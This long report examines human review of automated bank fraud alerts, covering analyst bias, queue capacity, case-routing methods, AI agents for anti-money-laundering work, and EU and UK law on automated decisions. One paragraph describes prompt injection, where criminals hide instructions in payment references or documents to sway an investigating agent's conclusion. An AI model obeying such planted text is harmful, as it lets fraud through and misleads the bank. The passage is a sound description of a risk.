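Releasing a payment may also take more work than leaving it on hold. If the bank asks for a written reason only when an analyst lifts a hold, a busy analyst can save time by refusing the payment. She may worry more about being blamed for a release, too. A fraud victim will complain, and the bank can trace the release to the analyst, while an honest customer whose payment is refused may give up without anyone discovering the mistake.

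Prison officials in Catalonia also rarely disagree with the risk score they use, which is called RisCanvi. They do so only 3.2% of the time, according to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite. One reason may be that a second person has to approve any change to the rating, but officials may also think that most of the ratings are right.

Green and Chen came closest to testing the effect of a default decision. One group received a form with the score's prediction already selected, which they could change with a click. Their performance did not differ significantly from that of people who only saw the score, so a preselected answer may have little effect by itself. But participants did not have to justify changes and faced no blame for bad ones, so the result is weak evidence about how reviewers would act under a rule that requires reasons only for releases.

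An analyst might also develop the opposite habit. If twelve of every thirteen held payments are legitimate, she may start releasing them almost automatically and miss more fraud. To find out which habit its analysts have, a bank could hold a set of similar payments, tell analysts about the hold for a random half, and describe the rest as routine checks. If analysts refuse more of the payments they know are on hold, the hold itself is influencing them.

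The bank may not want to correct a bias towards refusal. In the earlier example, analysts stopped 70% of held frauds and wrongly refused 3% of legitimate payments. Suppose the hold makes them more suspicious, so that they stop 80% and wrongly refuse 10%. Over 10,790 alerts, they would stop 80 more frauds and refuse about 700 more honest customers. At £2,000 for each missed fraud and £100 for each wrongful refusal, costs would fall by about £90,000. If the analysts refused those extra customers but stopped no more fraud, costs would rise by £70,000. The result depends on whether suspicion makes analysts look harder or just refuse more often, and on whether £100 covers what a refused customer loses.

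### Retraining on analysts' decisions

A bank can make a small bias larger by training its next model on its analysts' decisions. Suppose the current model overestimates the risk of payments to one small firm and holds 1,000 of them, of which 20 are fraudulent. Analysts stop 14 of the frauds but also refuse 98 honest payments. Customers later report the six frauds that got through.

If the bank records every refusal as fraud, its data will show 118 frauds in 1,000 payments, or 11.8%, when the true rate is 2%. The next model trained on this data would rate these payments as almost six times as risky as they are. Analysts could then refuse more of them because of the higher scores, and those refusals would seem to confirm the model's scores.

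The individual steps are plausible, but the experiments above were too short to show whether the whole loop occurs. Whether it does also depends on how a bank labels its data. A bank that counts only confirmed frauds would avoid the error in this example, but if it dropped all unconfirmed refusals, the most suspicious payments would disappear from the training data and the model might underestimate their risk. A safer method is to investigate a random sample of refusals, for instance by phoning the customers a week later, and use the results to estimate how many of the rest were fraud.

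*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) applies a similar idea to automation itself. Deng points out that the labels a bank needs to judge its automated decisions exist only for selected cases and arrive late. The proposed method automates an action only for groups of cases where recent audits support it, and leaves the rest to analysts. In tests on three public datasets with simulated audits, it automated between 67% and 84% of cases when fraud patterns stayed the same. The audits are useful only if auditors do not copy the original decision, so the method still needs a way to keep reviewers independent.

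### Which remedies have support

The best-tested remedy is to ask for a person's judgement before showing her the score. In Green and Chen's experiment, people who gave their judgement first made the most accurate predictions of any group, though they rated only about 1% higher than people who saw the score from the start. Asking first also cut the racial difference in the score's influence from 0.38 to 0.07. Part of the benefit seems to have come from practice, since even the predictions they made before seeing the score were better than those of people who never saw one.

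The benefit of judging first can disappear once the person sees the advice. In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, 66% of the people who judged first were right about the misleading case, but only 43% were right after seeing the wrong assessment. That was not significantly better than the 34% among those who saw the advice first. A bank should therefore keep the analyst's first judgement and send disagreements to someone else, instead of asking the analyst to think again. Agudo and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which the AI gives a second opinion and an independent person or committee settles disagreements, but they did not test it.

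Hiding the score has less effect when the queue contains only alerts, because analysts still know that the software flagged every payment as suspicious. A bank could mix in some ordinary payments so that analysts can't assume every payment was flagged, but they would have to spend time reviewing the extra payments.

A blind second review would show how often analysts disagree when they cannot see the score or each other's decisions. Reviewing a random 5% of the 10,790 alerts would mean about 540 extra reviews and cost roughly £3,200 at £6 each. The sample should include both releases and refusals. Catalonia requires a second approval only for overrides, so it cannot catch a bad decision to follow the score. Michigan's re-examination shows that a second review can uncover wrong decisions, although it came years too late for many of the people affected. The experiments here do not show whether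 analysts are more careful when they know a second review may follow.

Bono used planted test cases to measure mistakes but did not test whether the cases reduce them. A bank could insert old payments with known outcomes and count how often each analyst gets them wrong. If an analyst wrongly refused 10% of 50 legitimate test payments, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points, so the bank would need several hundred to compare individual analysts closely. Analysts also cannot phone the customer about an old payment, so these cases test how they read a file but leave out the call, which may be the most important part of the job.

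Requiring a reason for both outcomes would remove the extra work of releasing a payment. This change is easy to adopt and fair, but these studies don't test its effect on accuracy. Analysts may paste in the same sentence every time. Requiring a specific fact, such as what the customer said on the phone, would be more useful because an analyst cannot supply one without looking for it.

Override rates are easy to track but can be misleading. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, the judges who beat the score overrode it about as often as the others. But when fraud is rare, an extreme rate can still reveal a problem, even if the bank doesn't know the outcome of each payment. Only 800 of the 10,790 alerts in the example are fraud, so if analysts refused half of the flagged payments, at least 85% of those refusals would be wrong.

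Feedback may need more care than the other remedies. In Green and Chen's experiment, people who learned the outcome after every case did worse than people who saw only the score. After the first outcome, many of them moved their predictions towards 0% or 100%, as if a single result had proved a moderate probability wrong. An analyst who hears about each fraud she missed might become too strict in the same way. A monthly summary of her releases and refusals might avoid this, but the experiment did not include one.

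Explanations and warnings have not done much better. Telling people which facts had raised or lowered a score did not significantly improve their predictions over showing the score alone. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one, despite the warning. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers clearer guidelines on when to override a machine and data on their own performance. Participants had asked for better guidance, but the study did not test either measure.

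### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, one of the two researchers behind the 2019 experiments, argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight can legitimise bad tools. An agency may adopt a score that it could not justify using without human review, on the grounds that a person will catch the mistakes. If the person cannot catch them, the policy offers reassurance but little protection. It also gives the agency and the developer someone else to blame when a decision goes wrong.

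Green and Chen cite *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court required a notice about the limitations of COMPAS, the commercial risk score, and stressed that courts should use discretion in each case. This assumes that judges can tell when a score is unreliable, which the participants in the experiments could not do. Green also argues, as Agudo and colleagues report, that judging whether an algorithm's prediction is right is harder than making one's own. He would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that their form of oversight works, before adopting it.

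Defenders of human review can reply that imperfect reviewers may still prevent serious harm. Allegheny's workers investigated many children whose scores were wrongly low, and a fully automatic system would have missed them. Green's experiments used online workers with no experience of the job and no way to gather new facts. Evidence that such people cannot correct a score is a stronger reason to test real reviewers before relying on them, much as Green asks, than to remove them from a system that will operate anyway.

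But the reply does not justify a tool that is bad to begin with. Michigan gave fraud decisions back to trained staff in August 2015. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges still reversed or modified the agency's decision in 41% of all cases, though this figure was not limited to fraud and may include some older decisions. The agency said that appeal hearings often brought out facts it had not had. A reviewer with only the computer's file and rules is much less likely to find its mistakes.

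## Whether there are enough analysts, and whether AI agents can do the work

An analyst can correct the score only on alerts she has time to open. A bank that is short of analysts can hold fewer payments, plan its shifts better, assign cases more carefully, or hand some of the work to AI agents. How much each option helps depends on how quickly alerts arrive and how long they can wait.

### How a queue of alerts fills up

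Suppose an alert takes six minutes to review, so that five analysts can decide 50 an hour, and that each hold lasts 30 minutes, as on Pix during the day. The share of the team's time that the alerts would take up is its utilisation:

**utilisation = alerts per hour × hours per alert / number of analysts**

At 40 alerts an hour, utilisation is 80% and most alerts wait only briefly. At 60 an hour, it is 120% and the queue grows by ten alerts every hour. After two and a half hours, 25 alerts are waiting, which is half an hour's work for the team. If the analysts take alerts in order of arrival, they now open each one just before its hold runs out and seldom finish in time, even though the team has five-sixths of the capacity it needs. If they took the newest alert first, they would decide 50 of every 60 alerts in time and the other ten would expire.

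A longer hold lets a team catch up after a busy afternoon, but it only delays the effects of a permanent shortage. If the team had 72 hours to decide each case and worked around the clock, the same overload would build a backlog of 3,600 alerts in 15 days. Alerts would then start to expire as before, and every honest customer in the queue would be waiting three days.

Banks set the alert threshold, so they can always limit alerts to the number their analysts can review. The model in the earlier example would raise about 150,000 false alerts a day across all UK Faster Payments. Reviewing them at £6 each would cost roughly £330 million a year. If the model flagged 80% of the £460.9 million that scam victims lost in 2025, and analysts stopped 70% of that amount, the reviews would save about £258 million. That is less than they would cost, so the banks would do better to raise the threshold and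 review fewer payments.

At OCBC, a bank in Singapore, a model that looks for money mules scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, but analysts can investigate only about 100 of them, according to *Detection, Attribution, Narration*.

### Six analysts and three in a simulation of Pix

PixSim, the simulator that Zeimarani and colleagues released in September 2026, shows how staffing can change fraud losses. It models 1.08 million accounts making about 36 million payments a month. A rule passes, holds or blocks each payment based on its score. Analysts review held payments in the order they arrive, and any payment they don't decide on in time goes through.

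With six analysts, the results were:

| Rule | Share of victims' money lost |
|---|---|
| Pass every payment | 78.5% |
| Hold payments above a fixed score, up to an hourly limit | 40.8% |
| Hold payments above a score that rises as the queue grows | 22.1% |
| Hold payments above a fixed score and block the highest scores automatically | 12.1% |

Automatic blocks helped partly because they took up no review time. They also stopped every fraud they were applied to, while the simulated analysts released many of the frauds they reviewed. Zeimarani and colleagues assumed that an analyst stops 85% of account takeovers but only 55% of scams in which a criminal talks the victim into paying, which averages about 61% across the simulated mix of frauds.

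With three analysts, the rule with automatic blocks no longer did better than the rule that responds to the queue. It lost 32.0% of victims' money, compared with 31.4% for the other rule. Tests of four team sizes, on ten of the simulation's twenty artificial worlds, show how the change happened.

| Analysts | Alerts expired, fixed rule with blocks | Money lost, fixed rule with blocks | Alerts expired, queue-based rule | Money lost, queue-based rule |
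|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 13% | 1% | 22% |
| 5 | 19% | 18% | 1% | 22% |
| 4 | 59% | 29% | 3% | 24% |
| 3 | 77% | 34% | 12% | 32% |

Losing one of six analysts caused only minor problems, but losing two left most of the fixed rule's alerts unread. Reading all the alerts would have taken about five people, so a team of three would have missed at least 40% of them in any order. Reading them in order of arrival probably accounts for much of the gap between that minimum and the actual 77%, but Zeimarani and colleagues did not try another order. With four analysts, the queue-based rule seemed to do better than the fixed one, but a repeat on ten other worlds did not confirm this.

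These totals overstate how well the fixed rule works for a single bank. PixSim applies the same rule at every institution, so some of the money counts as saved because another bank stopped a mule from forwarding it. With six analysts, the fixed rule stopped 56.5% of the money before it left the victim's account, and the queue-based rule stopped 51.6%. With three analysts, the fixed rule stopped 24.4% and the queue-based rule 40.2%. A bank that is often short of staff therefore has good reason to adjust its threshold to the queue.

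Better shift planning also reduced losses without adding analyst hours. When the simulated team had the same number of analysts working at all hours, 52% of the fixed rule's alerts expired. When staffing followed the daily pattern of payments, 2% did, and the share of money lost fell from about 27% to 12%. This assumes that analysts are interchangeable, but HMRC did not trust the temporary staff available for its Child Benefit checks to do the payroll check.

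A surge of fraud can overwhelm even a well-planned team. With five times as much fraud and the same six analysts, every rule stopped only 9% to 16% of victims' money before it left the account.

### What a poor score does to the queue

The simulated score was good, with about a 95% chance of ranking a fraudulent payment above a legitimate one. Zeimarani and colleagues also tested worse scores by adding random noise. When the noise lowered that chance to 82%, the fixed rule with blocks still reduced losses by about a quarter compared with doing nothing. At 70%, the rule refused about 423,000 legitimate payments in 20 days. Counting the assumed harm to those customers, its total cost was 7.8 times the value of the victims' money at stake, so passing every payment would have been far better.

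The rule failed because the noise pushed many scores up to the maximum, which was also the cutoff for blocking, so the rule refused all of those payments. The queue-based rule failed sooner but did less harm. Its threshold could not rise above 0.999, so it kept sending alerts to an already overwhelmed team, and 99% of the alerts expired.

A good overall ranking does not guarantee a useful queue either. When the researchers removed the recipient's payment history from the model, the chance that it ranked a fraud above a legitimate payment rose from 94% to 99%, but the share of victims' money that the fixed rule held or blocked fell from 88% to 43%. The overall measure mostly reflects how well a model separates fraud from millions of ordinary payments that no analyst would see. For a bank with a small team, the amount of fraud in the few hundred alerts the team can read is a more useful measure.

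The fixed rule's system refused roughly 404 legitimate payments in 20 days, of which analysts refused 361 and the automatic block 43. The researchers found no public figures for analysts' accuracy or speed, so they assumed that analysts wrongly refuse 3% of the legitimate payments they review and that a typical review takes six minutes. The 361 refusals are 3% of about 12,000 legitimate payments reviewed, so they reflect that assumption and are not evidence that people make more mistakes than machines. The fall-off in a short-staffed team follows from the arithmetic of queues and would probably appear under other assumptions too, but the team size at which one rule overtakes another might change.

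### What happens to unread alerts

More analysts stop more fraud only if unread payments would otherwise go through, as they do on Pix. Let q be the share of alerts that analysts read in time and c the share of frauds they stop among those. The share of flagged frauds that the bank stops is then:

**q × c if unread payments go through, or q × c + (1 − q) if the bank refuses them**

In the earlier example, the bank's alerts included 800 frauds and 9,990 honest payments. Analysts stopped 70% of the frauds and wrongly refused 3% of the honest payments. The table shows what happens if they read all the alerts or a random half.

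| | Frauds stopped | Honest payments refused |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts read every alert | 560 | 300 |
| They read half, and the rest go through | 280 | 150 |
| They read half, and the bank refuses the rest | 680 | 5,145 |

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) found the same pattern in a mathematical model of cyberattack alerts. When analysts reviewed all the alerts instead of about an eighth, false alarms fell from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the share of attacks detected also fell, from 97.1% to 88.5%. The paper presents this as evidence that full human review is not the best policy. Detection fell because the model assumes that software stops every attack in an unread alert and that analysts wrongly dismiss 10% of the attacks they review. If unread alerts had no effect, as on Pix, more review would have raised detection.

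### Matching cases to analysts

A bank can also get more from the same team by sending each case to the person most likely to decide it correctly. Chow's reject option sends a person the cases on which the machine is unsure. This wastes effort when the person is no better at them. Learning to defer, which David Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, also estimates how likely the person is to be right. If p is the probability of fraud and aⱼ is the chance that analyst j decides this case correctly, then with all errors equally bad:

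**the machine decides when max(p, 1 − p) is greater than aⱼ for every analyst j**

Otherwise the case goes to the analyst most likely to be right. A bank could use this method to benefit from differences in skill like those among the bail judges, 10% of whom beat the score.

Leitão and colleagues explain why early versions were impractical for fraud teams. Most needed a human decision on every past case, and those designed for teams needed every analyst's decision on every past case. They also ignored how many cases each analyst could handle, so an analyst who was better than everyone else at everything would receive the whole queue. Some versions trained the machine only on the cases it was likely to keep, so it couldn't advise analysts on the other cases or take over when analysts were away.

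*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method designed to avoid these problems. One model estimates the probability of fraud. A second estimates how likely each analyst is to be right on a new case, and it learns this from past cases that each need only one analyst's decision. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases together, within each analyst's limit for that batch.

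Assigning the whole batch together matters because the best analyst for one case may be needed more on another. Suppose a bank has one simple case and one hard case, and two analysts who can each take one. Ana is right 95% of the time on simple cases and 90% on hard ones, while Ben is right 90% and 60% of the time, respectively. If the bank gives Ana the simple case because she is better at it than Ben, he gets the hard one, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Swapping the cases raises that to 1.8.

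The researchers tested DeCCaF on alerts about bank account applications, with teams of nine simulated analysts. In one typical setting, a missed fraud counted as about 17.5 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The table gives the weighted total of errors per 100 alerts, with a missed fraud counted as 1.

| Who decided the alerts | Cost of errors |
|---|---|
| Nobody: all refused | 4.79 |
| Machine only | 4.58 |
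| Analysts and machine, cases assigned at random | 4.0 |
| Analysts and machine, rival learning-to-defer method | 3.63 |
| Analysts and machine, DeCCaF | 3.4 |

DeCCaF did significantly better than the rival method in five of six settings and reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In the sixth, it did no better than random assignment. Its model of the analysts had failed there, ranking their chances of being right less accurately than guessing would.

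The analysts in these tests are formulas that turn the facts of a case into a probability of error. The researchers required each one to do better, on average, than refusing every alert, so the tests cannot show that real analysts are worth having. The researchers also knew the true answer for every case, including refused applications, where a bank usually would not know it.

An earlier test on the FiFAR dataset, with a pool of 50 artificial analysts, was less encouraging. Alves and colleagues compared a simple method with two that modelled each analyst. The simple method refused the cases with the top 5% of scores, sent the next highest to analysts at random until they reached capacity, and accepted the rest. With the full pool, it had the lowest cost in every setting they reported. Its cost was around 755, compared with about 780 for the other two methods and 918 for the machine alone.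 Modelling did help when the pool contained only analysts with simple habits, such as nearly always agreeing with the score. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to learn subtler differences, and they stress that artificial analysts cannot replace real ones.

A real bank would have to collect that data. DeCCaF's training used about 2,900 decisions per analyst, which is nearly 12 weeks of work at 50 alerts a day. The bank would also have to treat its analysts fairly. If the best analyst gets the hardest cases, her error rate may rise above that of colleagues who get easy ones. The DeCCaF paper proposes assigning every analyst some cases at random, so that the bank could compare analysts fairly and see whether their skills had changed.

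### AI agents as investigators

Several banks are adding AI agents that investigate alerts themselves, instead of rationing analysts' time. These agents are language models that can look things up as well as write. In *AMLBench* (2026), which tests agents on tracing stolen funds in real cryptocurrency incidents, the model receives the case and a few initial clues, chooses a search, reads the results and uses them to choose the next one. It stops when it has a complete answer to submit. In a bank, the searches would cover account history, logins, the customer's identity documents and previous alerts.

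Most of the published examples concern money laundering, where a bank usually has days to decide, rather than payments that are held only briefly. The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* describes the most automated example, at a British bank. The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* covers a product from the banking software company FIS, and The Paypers' *Genpact launches banking analyst suite for AML reviews* covers one from Genpact, which runs back-office work for banks.

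| Bank | What the agent does | What a person does | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling (UK) | Investigates the alert and issues a decision within 17 seconds | Not disclosed | Speed only |
| Amalgamated Bank (US), with FIS | Gathers evidence and recommends a decision | Confirms before any case closes | Projected time savings |
| AMP (Australia and New Zealand), with Genpact | Carries out the full first-level investigation and recommends the next step | Approves any regulated action | Projected time and cost savings |

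A second North American bank, BMO, was helping to develop the FIS agent in May 2026, according to The Paypers' *FIS and Anthropic launch Financial Crimes AI Agent*. Simpler forms of AI are already common. In a Chartis Research survey, one in three banks had AI fully operational in fraud prevention, and over 20% had it fully operational in monitoring for money laundering.

At Starling's speed of 17 seconds per alert, AI agents would eliminate a shortage of reviewers. About 30 copies of such an agent could review 150,000 alerts in a day. Human analysts taking six minutes per alert would need about 2,100 seven-hour shifts to do the same work.

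Speed is useful only if the decisions are good, and none of the three banks has published an error rate. Starling has not disclosed its agent's false-positive rate or how many alerts the agent handles. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, reviewed 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation. None gave a clear figure for the time or cost per decision or showed whether the model's stated confidence was reliable, and only three involved human users. The review covers little fraud work inside banks, because banks rarely publish details that could help criminals.

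OCBC, which has published more than most, reports that analysts confirmed 61% of alerts as money mules under its older rules and 89% with its new model and AI-written explanations. Monthly alerts also rose from 211 to 302, which implies that confirmed mules rose from about 129 to 269 a month. The improvement is large enough that much of it is probably real, but the analysts read the explanations before confirming the alerts, so some of the extra confirmations could come from persuasive wording. OCBC could test this by having other analysts judge a sample of the same customers without the explanations.

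Bono's trial with phishing emails comes closest to a direct comparison between an agent and human investigators. Microsoft's agent had made no mistakes on the trial's emails, whereas analysts working without it misjudged 18% of the malicious ones and 35% of the harmless ones. A well-tested agent might therefore be a better reviewer than a tired person with six minutes. But an email contains most of the evidence needed to judge it, while a scam payment may look normal until someone asks the customer about it. The three bank agents work from the bank's records, so they cannot replace that phone call, which is the strongest argument for having analysts.

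A bank that lets an agent close alerts needs to check a large sample of the closures. Suppose the agent closes 9,900 of the 10,790 alerts in the earlier example, and analysts re-examine 300 of those and find no fraud. The bank can then be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the closures were wrong. But 1% of 9,900 is 99 frauds, about one in eight of the 800 the model had flagged. To lower that limit to 0.1%, analysts would have to check about 3,000 closures and find no fraud. For money laundering, even a careful check produces only a second opinion, because the bank seldom learns whether the customer was guilty.

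Criminals will also test the agent, for example by hiding instructions in payment references, messages or documents that it may read. This attack, known as prompt injection, is intended to change the agent's conclusion. Gabani found that fraud studies usually leave out tests against such attacks. A trick that works on one copy of an agent is likely to work on all of them, while human analysts may not all fall for the same lie.

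Starling has good reason to test its agent carefully. In 2024 the FCA fined the bank almost £29 million because its controls against financial crime had not kept up with its growth from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. According to The Paypers, the bank had no formal method for testing its sanctions screening and no management data on the alerts the screening produced. An agent can clear a backlog, but without such tests and data, managers could not tell whether it was clearing the right cases.

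US state bank supervisors have recently published a framework for overseeing AI, according to Jones Walker's *The Good, The Bad, And The Ugly Of Banking AI* (2026). The law firm argues that banks cannot hand responsibility for compliance to technology, and it cites the Bank of America penalty as a warning against relying too much on automated monitoring. The warning is fair, but the bank's own tests had found the faults and people failed to act on them.

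### What a case summary leaves for the analyst

At Amalgamated Bank, a person must confirm each decision after reading the agent's summary. If the agent does the searching and leaves the thinking to the analyst, a small team could have time to judge many more cases properly. The analyst could equally end up only signing what the agent has written. The time savings that vendors promise are some indication of which outcome they expect.

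FIS says the main bottleneck is gathering evidence, which takes analysts 40% to 60% of an investigation, according to research it cites by AnChain.AI, another technology company. Amalgamated Bank projects that the agent will cut the time for first-level reviews by more than 90%. If an analyst spends half of a ten-minute review gathering evidence and the agent takes over all of that work, five minutes of judgement remain. To reach a 90% cut, the analyst would have to make that judgement in one minute, which is 80% less time. For the deeper investigations that follow, the bank projects a cut of about 98%, which would reduce a three-hour case to less than four minutes.

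Some of that reduction may be harmless, because a well-organised file is quicker to read than a pile of records. But nobody can phone a customer, listen to her and weigh the answer in one minute. The consultancy McKinsey makes a more modest estimate, expecting agents to reduce human effort in these investigations by 30% to 50%, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*. That is about what a bank would save if agents gathered the evidence and people still did the rest of the work. McKinsey also says that 30% to 50% of a network of agents may have to work on checking quality and keeping decisions traceable. These claims come from a consultancy that advises clients on the technology, but they are consistent with people continuing to make judgements.

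McKinsey found that agents' reports were more complete than analysts' when measured against a checklist. But a report can cover every item and still reach the wrong conclusion, and an orderly report may discourage the reader from looking further. Links to the original records, which FIS provides for every statement, make it easier for a reader to catch an invented fact, but are less helpful for noticing that the agent never looked for something important.

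The agent's instructions can also bias its summary. OCBC's language model receives the ten facts that most affected the score, with instructions to write up red flags, reasons and references to the evidence. Some of these facts may have lowered the score, but the format has no heading for innocent explanations. An analyst who reads only the summary may learn why the scoring model raised the alert without learning anything that would help her disagree with it.

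*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a better format. Its system outputs a recommendation with a short set of cited evidence, its level of uncertainty, and the missing information that would change its conclusion. For a £9,000 deposit that might come from selling a car, the summary could include a note that a receipt from the sale would clear the customer. The analyst then knows what to ask for, and the answer may be a fact that wasn't available to the agent or reflected in the score.

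A bank could go further and withhold the recommendation until the analyst has recorded her own view, since people in some of the earlier experiments judged better when they decided first. It could also plant a few wrong recommendations, much as Bono did, and show them to some analysts while others see only the evidence. If the analysts who see the recommendations misjudge many more of these cases, their approval adds little protection.

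Halving the time per review would give three analysts roughly the capacity of six. In PixSim, moving from three analysts to six cut the fixed rule's losses from 32% of victims' money to 12%. Expecting the same gain from faster reviews assumes that analysts are as accurate when they read the agent's account of each case as when they build their own.

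## What the law requires a person to decide

If an AI agent prepares a case and an analyst approves it within a minute, European law may treat the decision as made by software alone. The EU restricts such decisions when they seriously affect someone, while the UK allows most of them if safeguards are in place. In the United States, the Constitution requires government agencies, but not private banks, to follow a fair procedure.

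### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying only on automated processing to assess someone's behaviour.

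Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if there is a decision, software alone makes it, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

As an exception, software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

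The second exception matters most for fraud, because the introductory text names fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as something a law may authorise. That text does not authorise any monitoring, so a bank or agency still needs a law that does. A bank could also argue that automated screening is necessary for its contract with the customer, since nobody could check every instant payment by hand. This argument is weaker for a final refusal if the bank could have held the payment until an analyst was free.

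A decision can still fall under Article 22 when a person is involved. EU data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review", according to Rijo. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which a company can break even if nobody objects. The EU's highest court adopted that reading in 2023, and the European Commission later tried to change it.

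### When producing the score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its clients made the actual decisions.

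The court disagreed. It reasoned that "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to cover a calculated probability, that software produced this one, and that its effect was significant because lenders relied on it heavily. Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to enter, carry out or end a contract.

Otherwise, the CJEU explained, the applicant could be left without an explanation. SCHUFA would not owe one because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain a score without knowing how it was calculated. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells fraud scores to banks, if the banks nearly always refuse the customers it rates as risky.

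How far people defer to a score therefore became a legal question. The CJEU relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The judgment sets no percentage, so it is unclear how often a lender would have to depart from the scores for the scores to stop counting as decisions.

In the earlier example, the score alone determined which payments were held, because software paused every payment that reached the threshold. The score was far from decisive for refusals, since analysts released 92% of held payments. The hold and the refusal therefore need separate legal assessments.

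Override rates can mislead a court as easily as a bank. If a score is right in 97% of cases, perfect reviewers would override it only 3% of the time, hardly more often than reviewers who never read the files. A court could learn more by checking whether reviewers caught the errors in the 3% of cases where the score was wrong.

### The right to an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled on how much a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her too risky. The information the credit company gave her suggested that her credit was good, so it did not explain the refusal.

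The CJEU held that people have a right to understand which of their data an automated decision used and how. Without that understanding, they cannot use their right to contest the decision. A company cannot respect this right by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

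If a bank holds a payment, such an explanation might be that the bank would have released it if the recipient's account had been a year old. An honest customer could then show that she knows the recipient, but a fraudster could use an older account next time.

Under the judgment, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law may not rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved. But the GDPR does let countries restrict these rights where necessary and proportionate, including to protect other people. Laws that stop banks from revealing money-laundering reports must meet these conditions.

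### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox calls this a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation can now let software make most significant decisions if it tells the people affected about those decisions and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

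Two restrictions remain. One covers decisions that use sensitive data. The other prevents an organisation from using a "recognised legitimate interest" as its legal basis. These interests are approved public purposes that an organisation can rely on without weighing its interests against the person's. Preventing crime is one of them, so a bank that lets software alone make significant fraud decisions needs a different legal basis.

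Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says a reviewer should assess the decision at a point where she can affect it, have the authority to change it, understand the system's limits and consider the relevant data. She must do this before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked cases have no reviewer. Designing the system does not count either, so a bank manager who chose the threshold has not taken part in the decisions that follow from it.

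The draft treats simple rules differently. If people set a rule in advance and software only applies it, as when a shop accepts only certain payment cards, the ICO considers that people made the decision. A bank might therefore argue that a rule that holds every first payment above £5,000 falls outside the Act, while a hold based on a model's assessment of the customer falls within it. Using the model, which is the more accurate method, could then bring heavier legal duties.

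Human intervention is a separate safeguard that applies after an automated decision, when the person asks for a review. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the organisation must respond without undue delay and within a month, or three months in complex cases. The one-month limit is too long for a customer whose payment is on hold for three days, but more useful to someone whose account stays frozen.

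All this guidance was still in draft in late 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that final guidance would follow in the summer. But on 13 November, the contents page of the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed it as forthcoming. A code of practice that courts must take into account is not expected to take effect until 2027.

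### Whether a hold is a significant decision

These rules do not cover a hold if its effect is too small, and neither the EU nor the UK sets a minimum time a hold must last to be covered. The GDPR's introductory text says that a decision "may include a measure", which suggests that even a provisional step can count as a decision.

In the most important regulatory decision so far, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 on 17 August 2026 for automated decisions about drivers and for telling them too little about those decisions. Software had temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare. It had also suspended drivers with low customer ratings, some permanently. The decisions significantly affected drivers because they could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked, according to *Automated decisions*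 (2026), an announcement by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint.

According to Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review. Banks defend automatic holds with much the same arguments. The Dutch authority was not persuaded, and its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said of the drivers, "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income".

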